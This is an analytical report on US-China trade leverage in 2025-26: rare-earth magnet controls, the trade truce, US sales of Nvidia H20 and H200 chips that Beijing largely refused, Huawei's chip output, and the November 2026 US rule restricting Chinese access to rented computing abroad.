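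Towards the United States it was more careful. After Busan, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, restricted Chinese telecoms operators, testing laboratories, drones, routers and undersea cables. Washington also limited imports of Chinese robots and power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. On 5 August 2026 China responded with a set of countermeasures, listed in China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026):

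- The Ministry of Commerce began to review each export of drones, drone parts and related technology to the United States individually.
- It barred six American organisations from doing business with anyone in China, because they had supported US sanctions over the Xinjiang region.
- It opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers.
- China's certification authority stopped American agencies from carrying out follow-up inspections of factories that make goods for the Chinese market.

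Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that the ministry also penalised an American testing company. Only the drone controls were likely to disrupt American manufacturers much, because Chinese companies dominate the supply of small drones and their parts. The countermeasures did not cover rare earths. The ministry called its response "overall restrained", and it had strong reasons to hold back, because Xi's state visit was seven weeks away and the truce was due to expire in November.

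The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a two-month extension on 23 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as saying that they had discussed "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". The summit that followed also produced plans for talks on AI and for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. Drew Thompson, a researcher in Singapore whom Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) quotes, called the result a "respectful, cordial stalemate". In November both governments formally extended their suspensions, the American one in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The main controls now stand as follows:

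| Control | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China: licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force, with general licences for some exports |
| China: wider rare-earth rules, including foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| China: near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
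| China: ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | April 2025 | Paused for two months from 10 November 2026, but exporters still need licences |
| United States: Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

If neither government acts by 10 January, the Affiliates Rule and China's October rules will both come back into effect. Each side therefore knows what it stands to lose if talks fail, and the dispute can escalate without either government ordering it. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling their disputes over chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected them to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

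### Why magnets work as a weapon

Rare earths are fairly common, and China's power over their supply comes more from refining and magnet production than from mining. It mines roughly 60 per cent of the world's rare earths used in magnets, refines about 90 per cent and makes over 90 per cent of the magnets. It also refines close to 100 per cent of the world's dysprosium and terbium. Refining is difficult because the metals are so chemically similar that a plant has to repeat the separation hundreds of times. The process also produces toxic and sometimes radioactive waste. Chinese companies have refined rare earths cheaply for decades, and low prices have driven many competitors out of business.

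A magnet cut-off works quickly because magnets are essential to products such as electric cars, and carmakers keep little spare stock. An electric car's motor typically contains one or two kilograms of magnets. They cost a tiny fraction of the car's price, but a shortage can stop an assembly line within weeks. The supplier gives up very little revenue. American chip controls cost the supplier much more, since Nvidia's chips are among the most expensive goods traded between the two countries.

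| | Chinese rare earths and magnets | AI chips that Washington can control |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | About 90% of refining and over 90% of magnets | TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, and Nvidia's designs provide about two-thirds of world capacity |
| What the target keeps | Magnets in finished machines and a small spare stock | All chips already delivered, but no rented computing time |
| Time until serious harm | Weeks | Months or years after a ban on sales, hours after an end to rentals |
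| Time to replace | About three years for a magnet plant, often ten or more for a new mine | Uncertain, because the best chips keep improving |
| Supplier's lost sales | Small | Large |

The two kinds of leverage therefore differ most in how quickly they do harm. In the first two months of a crisis, magnet shortages would close American factories, while Chinese AI companies cut off from new chips would keep using the ones they had. Two years later, the American factories might have found other suppliers, and the Chinese companies would have fallen well behind. If Washington could only ban chip sales, a short confrontation would favour China and a long one would favour the United States. Ending chip rentals would harm Chinese companies at once, so its timing would be closer to that of a magnet cut-off.

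Magnets are also easier to stockpile than AI chips. At the August 2026 rate, the United States would import about 6,100 tonnes a year. These would cost about $610 million at an illustrative price of $100 a kilogram, less than many single data centres. The tonnage and total cost exclude magnets inside imported motors and electronics. Unlike AI chips, the metal does not go out of date in storage. But factories make magnets to fit particular motors, so a stockpile of finished magnets could not serve every buyer. A government could store refined metal instead, but it would then need its own magnet plants.

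### How fast counter-leverage fades

Japan has been trying to escape its dependence on Chinese rare earths for longer than any other country. In 2010, during a dispute over a Chinese fishing captain whom Japan had arrested, China held back rare earths. Japan then financed the Australian producer Lynas, built up stocks and found ways to use less. Over the following decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. Despite this substantial fall, the restrictions of 2026 could still halve Japan's magnet imports in a month.

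The United States started later and is spending more. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine. The department also guaranteed the company a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product, so that cheap Chinese metal could not drive it out of business. MP planned a second magnet plant, due to start production in 2028, that would raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, more than the United States imports directly from China at the 2026 rate. Dysprosium and terbium are harder to replace, but Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, the first commercial output outside China in years.

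Small amounts of new supply could matter a lot, because in Clayton and colleagues' model a near-monopolist's power falls quickly when the first alternatives appear. If a few non-Chinese refineries could meet the needs of weapons makers and the most exposed car plants, Beijing would lose much of its ability to cause a crisis, even though it would still sell most of the world's magnets.

The export figures for 2026 do not yet point to such a decline. Foreign companies bought more Chinese magnets than ever in the first half of the year, even though the supply had stopped in 2025. Some were probably stockpiling, which would weaken China's leverage while the stocks lasted. But demand for electric cars and other machines is also growing, and the new plants may do no more than keep up.

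### Restraint or rehearsal

One reading of these events is that the two sides held back because each had shown it could hurt the other. Neither has reimposed the controls it suspended in November 2025. In August 2026 China targeted drones and printers rather than magnets. In November it threatened countermeasures against the new American rule on rented computing (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), but a week later it extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony (*China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

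The restraint covers only the tools each side used in 2025, though, and the conflict has partly moved elsewhere. Washington restricted Chinese routers and robots, and then Chinese access to rented compute, without breaking any term of the truce. China's rare earths appear to have protected the subsidiaries of listed companies from American controls, but they did not stop Washington from restricting rentals, one of the main ways Chinese companies get AI chips. The truce may also depend on who is in office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." If the truce does depend on the two leaders, the commitment problem remains for their successors.

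On the other reading, each use taught both governments to reach for these tools sooner and to prepare for the next round. The record only partly supports the claim that they acted sooner. After the American chip controls of October 2022, China took nine months to require licences for gallium and germanium, and it announced them just after the Dutch published their own controls. In December 2024 it responded within one day. It could hardly respond faster after that, and its replies in 2025 took two days and ten days. Its controls became broader instead, growing from seven rare earths to twelve and extending from goods leaving China to goods made abroad. The restrictions on Japan suggest that Beijing also came to see these tools as useful outside trade disputes.

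The second half, about substitutes, has better support. The Pentagon's price guarantee followed the spring shortages within three months, and China had been funding its own chip industry since long before them. Such preparation is consistent with the first reading, because a government can hold back now while it builds the means to act more freely later. If the American magnet plants open on schedule, Washington will risk less by cutting off chips again after 2028. That gives Beijing a reason to press its demands while its counter-leverage is still strong.

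Neither exchange led to military action, but this is only mildly reassuring. The design software halt lasted about five weeks and the Affiliates Rule six, and negotiations continued throughout. According to Copeland's theory, the danger comes when a state expects to lose supplies permanently, and in 2025 both governments had reason to expect supplies to resume.

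## Selling H20 and H200 chips to keep China dependent

In July 2025, Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China as part of the settlement over magnets. Officials also defended the sales as good strategy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Some supporters of the sales went further, arguing that Washington could later threaten to cut China off only if it first sold China enough chips to make it reliant on them.

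### What Washington approved and Beijing let in

Nvidia lost its H20 sales to China in April 2025, when BIS began to require a licence. In July the company said American officials had promised to grant it licences soon, according to Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had helped Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek rise. In August the administration made the sales conditional on receiving 15 per cent of the revenue.

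Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* describes energy-efficiency rules that counted against some American chips, and public warnings that the chips were a security risk. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in late July. But Nvidia had no licences for most of that quarter, so the lack of sales is weak evidence about the effect of Beijing's advice.

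On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20. The rule that followed in January covered chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to JD Supra, so it also applied to AMD's competing MI325X. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the product. The administration also capped China's purchases at half the number of chips sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House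 approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

The testing requirement gave the government a way to collect its 25 per cent. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that BIS still presumed it would deny any application to ship these chips to China from a third country. A chip made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States, where a proclamation of 14 January imposed a 25 per cent import duty on it.

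Few chips were shipped to China after the rule. In January David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, as Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews' *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). American reluctance was not the reason, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

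H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August. Washington had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In practice this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

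Two disclosures in November 2026 showed how wide the gap had become between the chip exports Washington allowed and the imports Beijing let in. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported the size of the Hong Kong stockpile. Two weeks later Brian Mast, a Republican critic of the sales, published licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

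| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to China | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | More than 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| Beijing was reportedly willing to admit | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Several large internet companies received | About 10,000 each |

The first two figures come from official records and may include chips other than the H200. The other three come from anonymous sources, and the reported Hong Kong stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stockpile, or the sources may have overstated its size. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's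 interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped these shipments and had no plans for more.

### Software lock-in

The best argument for selling these chips is that buyers come to depend on Nvidia's software, more than on the chips themselves. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades building CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made code for its processors. A company that writes its AI software with CUDA has to rewrite and retest much of it before using a competitor's chips, so it will probably buy from Nvidia again. Before the export controls, Nvidia supplied 90 per cent of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

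Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a professor of international affairs, argues in RealClearMarkets' *Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient* that as long as Chinese companies rely on American chips, Washington can influence Beijing's conduct by granting or refusing licences. He says Washington will lose this leverage once China has its own chips. He compares chips to the dollar, which gives Washington influence because so much of the world's trade and savings depends on it.

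The comparison with the dollar is of limited help, because a bank that uses dollars needs access to the American financial system every day, whereas a company that has bought a chip can use it without anyone's permission. Just Security compares chips to generators, which keep producing power whatever their manufacturer wants, rather than to a utility, which can disconnect its customers.

How much this matters depends on how long a ban lasts. Suppose a Chinese company buys the same number of H200s every year and retires each one after four years. If Washington bans sales, the share of its computing power that remains after *t* years is

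1 − *t*/4.

The company still has 94 per cent of its chips after three months, 75 per cent after a year and half after two years. Lock-in makes the loss worse, because the company cannot easily replace the retired chips with Huawei's, but it does not speed it up. Chip sales could therefore give Washington leverage in a dispute lasting years, but would give it very little in a crisis lasting weeks. Every extra chip sold beforehand also helps the buyer hold out longer. For this reason, Just Security recommends renting compute to China instead.

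Lock-in may also be weaker than its supporters think. Just Security points out that Anthropic moved most of its computing from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's and Google's, and Google DeepMind moved to Google's own. If American companies left Nvidia without any political pressure, Chinese companies whose government is urging them to leave can presumably do it too. But the American companies moved to chips that competed well with Nvidia's, while a Chinese company has to do the same rewriting of its software and ends up with slower hardware.

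Some Chinese companies are moving away from American chips anyway. DeepSeek still relied on them for training in 2025 but was adapting its software to run finished models on Chinese chips, and Huawei was working on ways to run CUDA programs on other hardware. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Inference, or running a finished model, is usually easier to move than training because it needs fewer chips working closely together, so lock-in is probably strongest in training.

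### Whether sales take customers from Huawei

Supporters also argue that Huawei loses revenue and experience whenever Nvidia sells a chip in China. Sheehan believes the 2022 controls sped up China's chip programme by forcing companies to look for domestic alternatives. The cut-offs of Tianhe-2 and Huawei give this some support, since they seem to have brought Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have had.

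The Institute for Progress answered this argument when Washington was considering sales of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip. It argued that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet existing demand, so losing some customers would not reduce its sales. Beijing could also create demand by keeping American chips out of parts of the economy. Huawei said in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

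While that shortage lasts, an H200 sold to China mostly adds to the country's compute rather than displacing domestic chips. If most of the 879,000 chips that BIS approved were H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could train on American chips during the years when a cut-off would hurt them most, then switch to domestic ones when those became good enough.

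There is still some case for selling. Huawei needs skilled users as well as buyers, because developers who work with its chips every day find the faults in its software and write the missing tools. A company with plenty of H200s has less reason to do that work. Selling H200s could therefore slow the improvement of Huawei's software even in years when Huawei sells every chip it makes, and this would matter more once Chinese factories caught up with demand. But nobody appears to have measured this effect, while the extra compute China gets from the sales is easy to count.

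The financial benefit to the United States was modest. A 25 per cent duty on $2.4 billion of chips would raise about $600 million. Nvidia had earned $33.8 billion from data-centre processors in a single quarter of 2025, so its research budget did not depend on the H200 trade.

### How much China can make for itself

China's dependence on foreign chips is still severe, going by the most detailed estimate of what Huawei can produce. Epoch AI worked out how much memory Huawei could obtain from each source in 2026, how many chips that memory would supply, and how much computing power the chips would have on paper. Its median estimate is 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025:

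| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile during 2026. Only 16 per cent would have high-bandwidth memory made in China. That share may be too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing this memory in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its supply.

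Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of the estimate's range. Huawei's best Ascend chip of 2026 does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The H200, which Beijing has been turning away, is therefore about twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip.

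Huawei compares better on some measures. If the 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it can move as much data per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300, and moving data matters more than raw speed for some inference work. Huawei also links 384 chips into one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. But Nvidia's software is better, so its customers get more of the advertised performance.

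Manufacturing limits Huawei in two ways. Without EUV machines, SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. It also loses more chips to defects, and the losses rise quickly with the size of the chip. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is roughly

*Y* = *e*^(−*DA*),

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. Huawei's 910C used two pieces of silicon of about 6.65 square centimetres each, while the 950 uses two of about 4. With an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 per cent of the larger pieces would work and 45 per cent of the smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made them smaller, at the cost of having less room for circuits.

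Memory limits Huawei's output more than factory capacity does, though. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026 and calculated that Huawei could make millions of processors a month from 20,000 of those wafers. It judged that SMIC could easily supply the domestic market. Epoch AI is more pessimistic about the number of finished chips because each processor also needs memory.

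Memory should become less scarce by 2028, but Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will then have 11 times as much high-bandwidth memory as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of it. Huawei's total output of computing power would therefore be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese makers supplied, it would reach only 11 per cent. These projections assume that the controls on chipmaking machines and memory hold, and that Chinese toolmakers do not produce a working EUV machine before 2030.

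### China's share of the world's compute

Estimates of the compute that China already has are less certain, partly because smuggling is not publicly recorded. One method is to add up domestic production and imports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China made itself, and 72 per cent in the United States.

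Another way to estimate China's stock of chips is to start from demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the computing power that China's AI services need, adds 128,000 H100-equivalents for training, and arrives at a minimum of 558,000. The whole stock is larger, because many chips are idle, in transit or in reserve at any time. If the rate of use across the whole stock is 20 per cent, the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or about 2.8 million. This figure depends heavily on the assumed rate, falling to 1.4 million at 40 per cent and rising to 5.6 million at 10 per cent.

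These figures exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what those companies can use. But they do suggest that domestic production cannot maintain China's position. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025. Huawei made about half of them. If Huawei's Chinese competitors together produced as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, the country's output would still be under 8 per cent of Nvidia's, and Nvidia's output is only part of the world total.

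Market shares overstate China's independence from Nvidia. Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China fell below 60 per cent in 2025, and *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes analysts who expect Chinese companies to take nearly the whole market. But Chinese chipmakers' share rises whenever Washington or Beijing keeps Nvidia out, even if they make no more chips than before. Prices are a better guide to whether buyers have found a substitute. According to AsiaOne, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier.

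This dependence persists mainly because the United States and its allies restrict the machines and memory that China needs to make its own chips, much as Pottinger proposed. The policy of selling chips has contributed little. Pottinger's plan also called for China to keep importing finished chips, so that it would have something to lose, but Beijing has largely declined to do so.

### What Beijing's refusals show

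Beijing has put limits on the H200 and left 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong, giving up computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. This is odd if Beijing feared only that Washington would stop selling, because a government that expects a ban should first buy as many chips as it can, as Chinese companies did with Samsung's memory in December 2024.

The limits make more sense if Beijing was worried about lock-in. Companies with large numbers of H200s would keep writing software for CUDA, and Huawei's tools would improve more slowly. The reported terms of Beijing's approvals fit this explanation. In July 2026, according to a report that AsiaOne cites, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. That would let companies use American chips where Chinese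 ones are weakest and get used to Chinese ones everywhere else. Supporters of chip sales may therefore be right that lock-in works, and Beijing may be restricting purchases for that reason.

This roughly matches Clayton and colleagues' model, in which governments limit their companies' purchases from a dominant supplier to protect the domestic alternative. Beijing chose a partial limit, whereas governments in the model's basic version impose a complete ban.

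China may have refused the chips for other reasons. It promotes domestic producers even in industries where nobody threatens its supplies, such as solar equipment, so it might have protected Huawei anyway. Officials also suspected that American chips contained hidden switches, and they may have hoped that refusing the H200 would get them something better. But Beijing was already funding domestic processors when Nvidia supplied 90 per cent of the country's AI compute, and it did not hold back imports on this scale. The controls are therefore a likely cause of the change, though not necessarily the only one.

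Washington gave Beijing little reason to think that supplies would last. It stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them again within about three months. After it approved the H200, Mast and fifteen other Republicans backed a bill to restrict such sales, although Sacks opposed the bill, ArcaMax reports. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a lasting commitment keeps customers buying, but Washington had not made one because it could stop granting licences at any time.

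Chinese companies have been much less reluctant than their government to buy Nvidia's chips. They have paid three times the old price for H200 servers, and some have bought smuggled ones. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to fall outside the American controls and have a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia after four years of restrictions, but Washington can no longer turn that preference into dependence without Beijing's consent, and Beijing has let in only small amounts of the more powerful chips. If Beijing lets the graphics cards in, Chinese companies will come to rely on another American product that Washington could cut off, although they would keep every card already delivered.

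## Rented computing and the US rule of November 2026

In a crisis, Washington could cut off China's rented compute faster than the rest of its compute, but for four years it restricted chip sales and not rentals. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for large rentals in other countries. The rule either leaves Washington without a cut-off to threaten or gives it a better way to make that threat.

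### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Tan describes two rental contracts. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. A month later Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, also Blackwell chips. That comes to $80,000 a chip, about twice Epoch AI's assumed cost of buying a newer B300, though the rent also has to cover the building, electricity and staff.

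Neither company could have imported these chips under American rules. The H200, from the previous generation, is still the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, as Treasury Secretary Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Tencent's 15,000 B200s have about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s. A single contract gave Tencent access to computing power equal to 4 per cent of Huawei's expected AI chip output in 2026.

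The total amount of compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is much less certain. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, cites an Institute for Progress forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rentals abroad. Rentals would then be about half as large as the stock that Chinese companies own. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that this stock is about two million H100-equivalents, so rentals would add about another million. That would take about thirty contracts the size of Tencent's, many more than Tan lists. Either most rentals are unreported, or the forecast leaves older chips out of China's total.

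Even a much smaller figure would matter, because the rented chips are newer than the ones China can import and because Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on them. According to Tan, Chinese customers have also reserved much of the compute that companies are building in Southeast Asia, under contracts lasting five to seven years.

### Reasons to leave rentals open

Nvidia argues that access to American compute keeps foreign developers using American technology. Rentals have an advantage over sales in this respect, because Beijing can hold H200s in Hong Kong, but a programmer in Hangzhou can use chips in a Malaysian data centre without anything passing through Chinese customs. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips keeps writing software for them, whether or not its government wants it to buy Huawei's. American companies also earn money from the data centres. Nvidia sells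 the chips, and large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

Leaving rentals open may also help American intelligence agencies. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan notes they could. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This argument is strongest for data centres inside the United States, which Tan thinks Chinese companies probably avoid because of the risk of surveillance. Washington would therefore lose less visibility by closing rentals in third countries than by closing them at home.

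Tan also doubts that individual renters get enough compute to matter much. INF Tech could adapt an advanced model with its 2,300 chips, but would need far more to train a new one. This is more reassuring about start-ups than about Alibaba and ByteDance.

The threat also has value while it is unused, and Tan thinks Washington can carry it out only once. If Washington acts too early, it gets a small benefit now but loses the threat for later, and Beijing spends even more on its own chips.

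Rented computing could technically be cut off a second time, though customers may be less willing to depend on it again after the first. Evidence from earlier cases is mixed. After Washington stopped and then resumed sales of the H20, Beijing discouraged purchases. But foreign manufacturers went back to Chinese magnets after the 2025 shortages because they had few other suppliers.

Chinese AI companies are more like the magnet buyers, because no Chinese provider can offer them a chip comparable to Blackwell. Most would probably start renting again if Washington let them. So Tan's "only once" is too strong a claim about the companies, though it may be right about their government, which decides how much to spend on replacing American chips.

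### Reasons to close them

The simplest argument against open rentals is that they defeat the purpose of the controls on sales. Washington bars the sale of Blackwell chips to China because of what the chips can do, and a rented chip can do most of the same things. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, calls rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls.

According to Tan, rented chips are good enough for training advanced models and analysing intelligence, but autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions need chips close at hand. This makes a sudden cut-off somewhat less dangerous, because China's weapons would keep working if its companies lost their accounts in Malaysia, and its leaders would therefore have little reason to strike before that happened.

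Supporters of restrictions also want to protect American AI companies. If Chinese developers can train on the same chips as OpenAI and Anthropic, they may match American models sooner and charge less for their own.

Holding the threat in reserve also has a drawback. A company that rents 15,000 B200s for two years and then loses access to them has no chips left, but it keeps every model it trained in that time. A cut-off would only stop the next model and interrupt services that run on rented chips. The longer Washington waits, the more China will already have benefited from the rented chips. The threat is therefore stronger against companies that rent chips to serve customers every day than against those that rent them to train a model once.

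Tan argues that closing rentals would also make chip licences more valuable. While Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips abroad, Beijing could turn H200s away and lose little. If China lost a million H100-equivalents of rented compute, the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could replace 60 per cent of it, and Beijing would find them much harder to refuse. Bessent still described "a paucity of orders" after the rule came out, which suggests that it had not yet had this effect.

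### How the rule came about

By late August 2026, the US government was openly considering limits on China's remote access to chips (Wang, 2026, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*). The warning gave Chinese companies time to start their largest training runs early.

A scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, probably hastened the decision. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the second week of November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Bessent then said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China (Tang 2026, *Trump administration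 moves to block China from indirect access*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" in the title is the administration's official term for AI. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

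This history suggests that Washington acted because of a domestic dispute over enforcement. BIS presented the rule as closing a gap in the controls on chip sales, and set no conditions that Beijing could meet to have it lifted. A threat carried out without a demand cannot win a concession, although Washington could still add a demand later.

### What the rule requires

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that move, and BIS had held that renting out computing power moves none of them. It took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position by putting a licence requirement on the chips rather than on the rental itself.

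The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). One of its two main parts requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips if the shipper knows they will go into a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to a significant volume of computing power. It covers companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, and a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese because of its parent. BIS already required a licence to send such companies advanced chips anywhere in the world, so the rule extends an existing control from owning chips to renting them.

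A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. The rule still covers American chips after a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own servers.

The other part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this part if the exporter reports on the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly.

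Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule also leaves them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have AI chips made through a design firm in a country such as Malaysia.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already supplied significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case and is taking public comments until 19 January.

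BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips or lower their standing in the export control system. It could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List.

Recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users, are exempt from the licence requirement for rentals. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. But the same chips can also train language models, and ByteDance does both kinds of work. A provider that does not monitor its customers will have to rely on what they tell it about how they use the chips, so the exemption raises the same problem that the argument from distrust starts with.

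### Where the threshold falls

The requirement for rentals applies above 12 million units of aggregate TPP, the sum over all the chips to which the customers have access. CSIS's conversion of the old AI Diffusion quota implies a TPP of about 36,000 for a B200 and 61,000 for a GB300. The threshold therefore works out as follows:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips that reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
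| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 330 |
| GB300 | 61,000 | About 200 |

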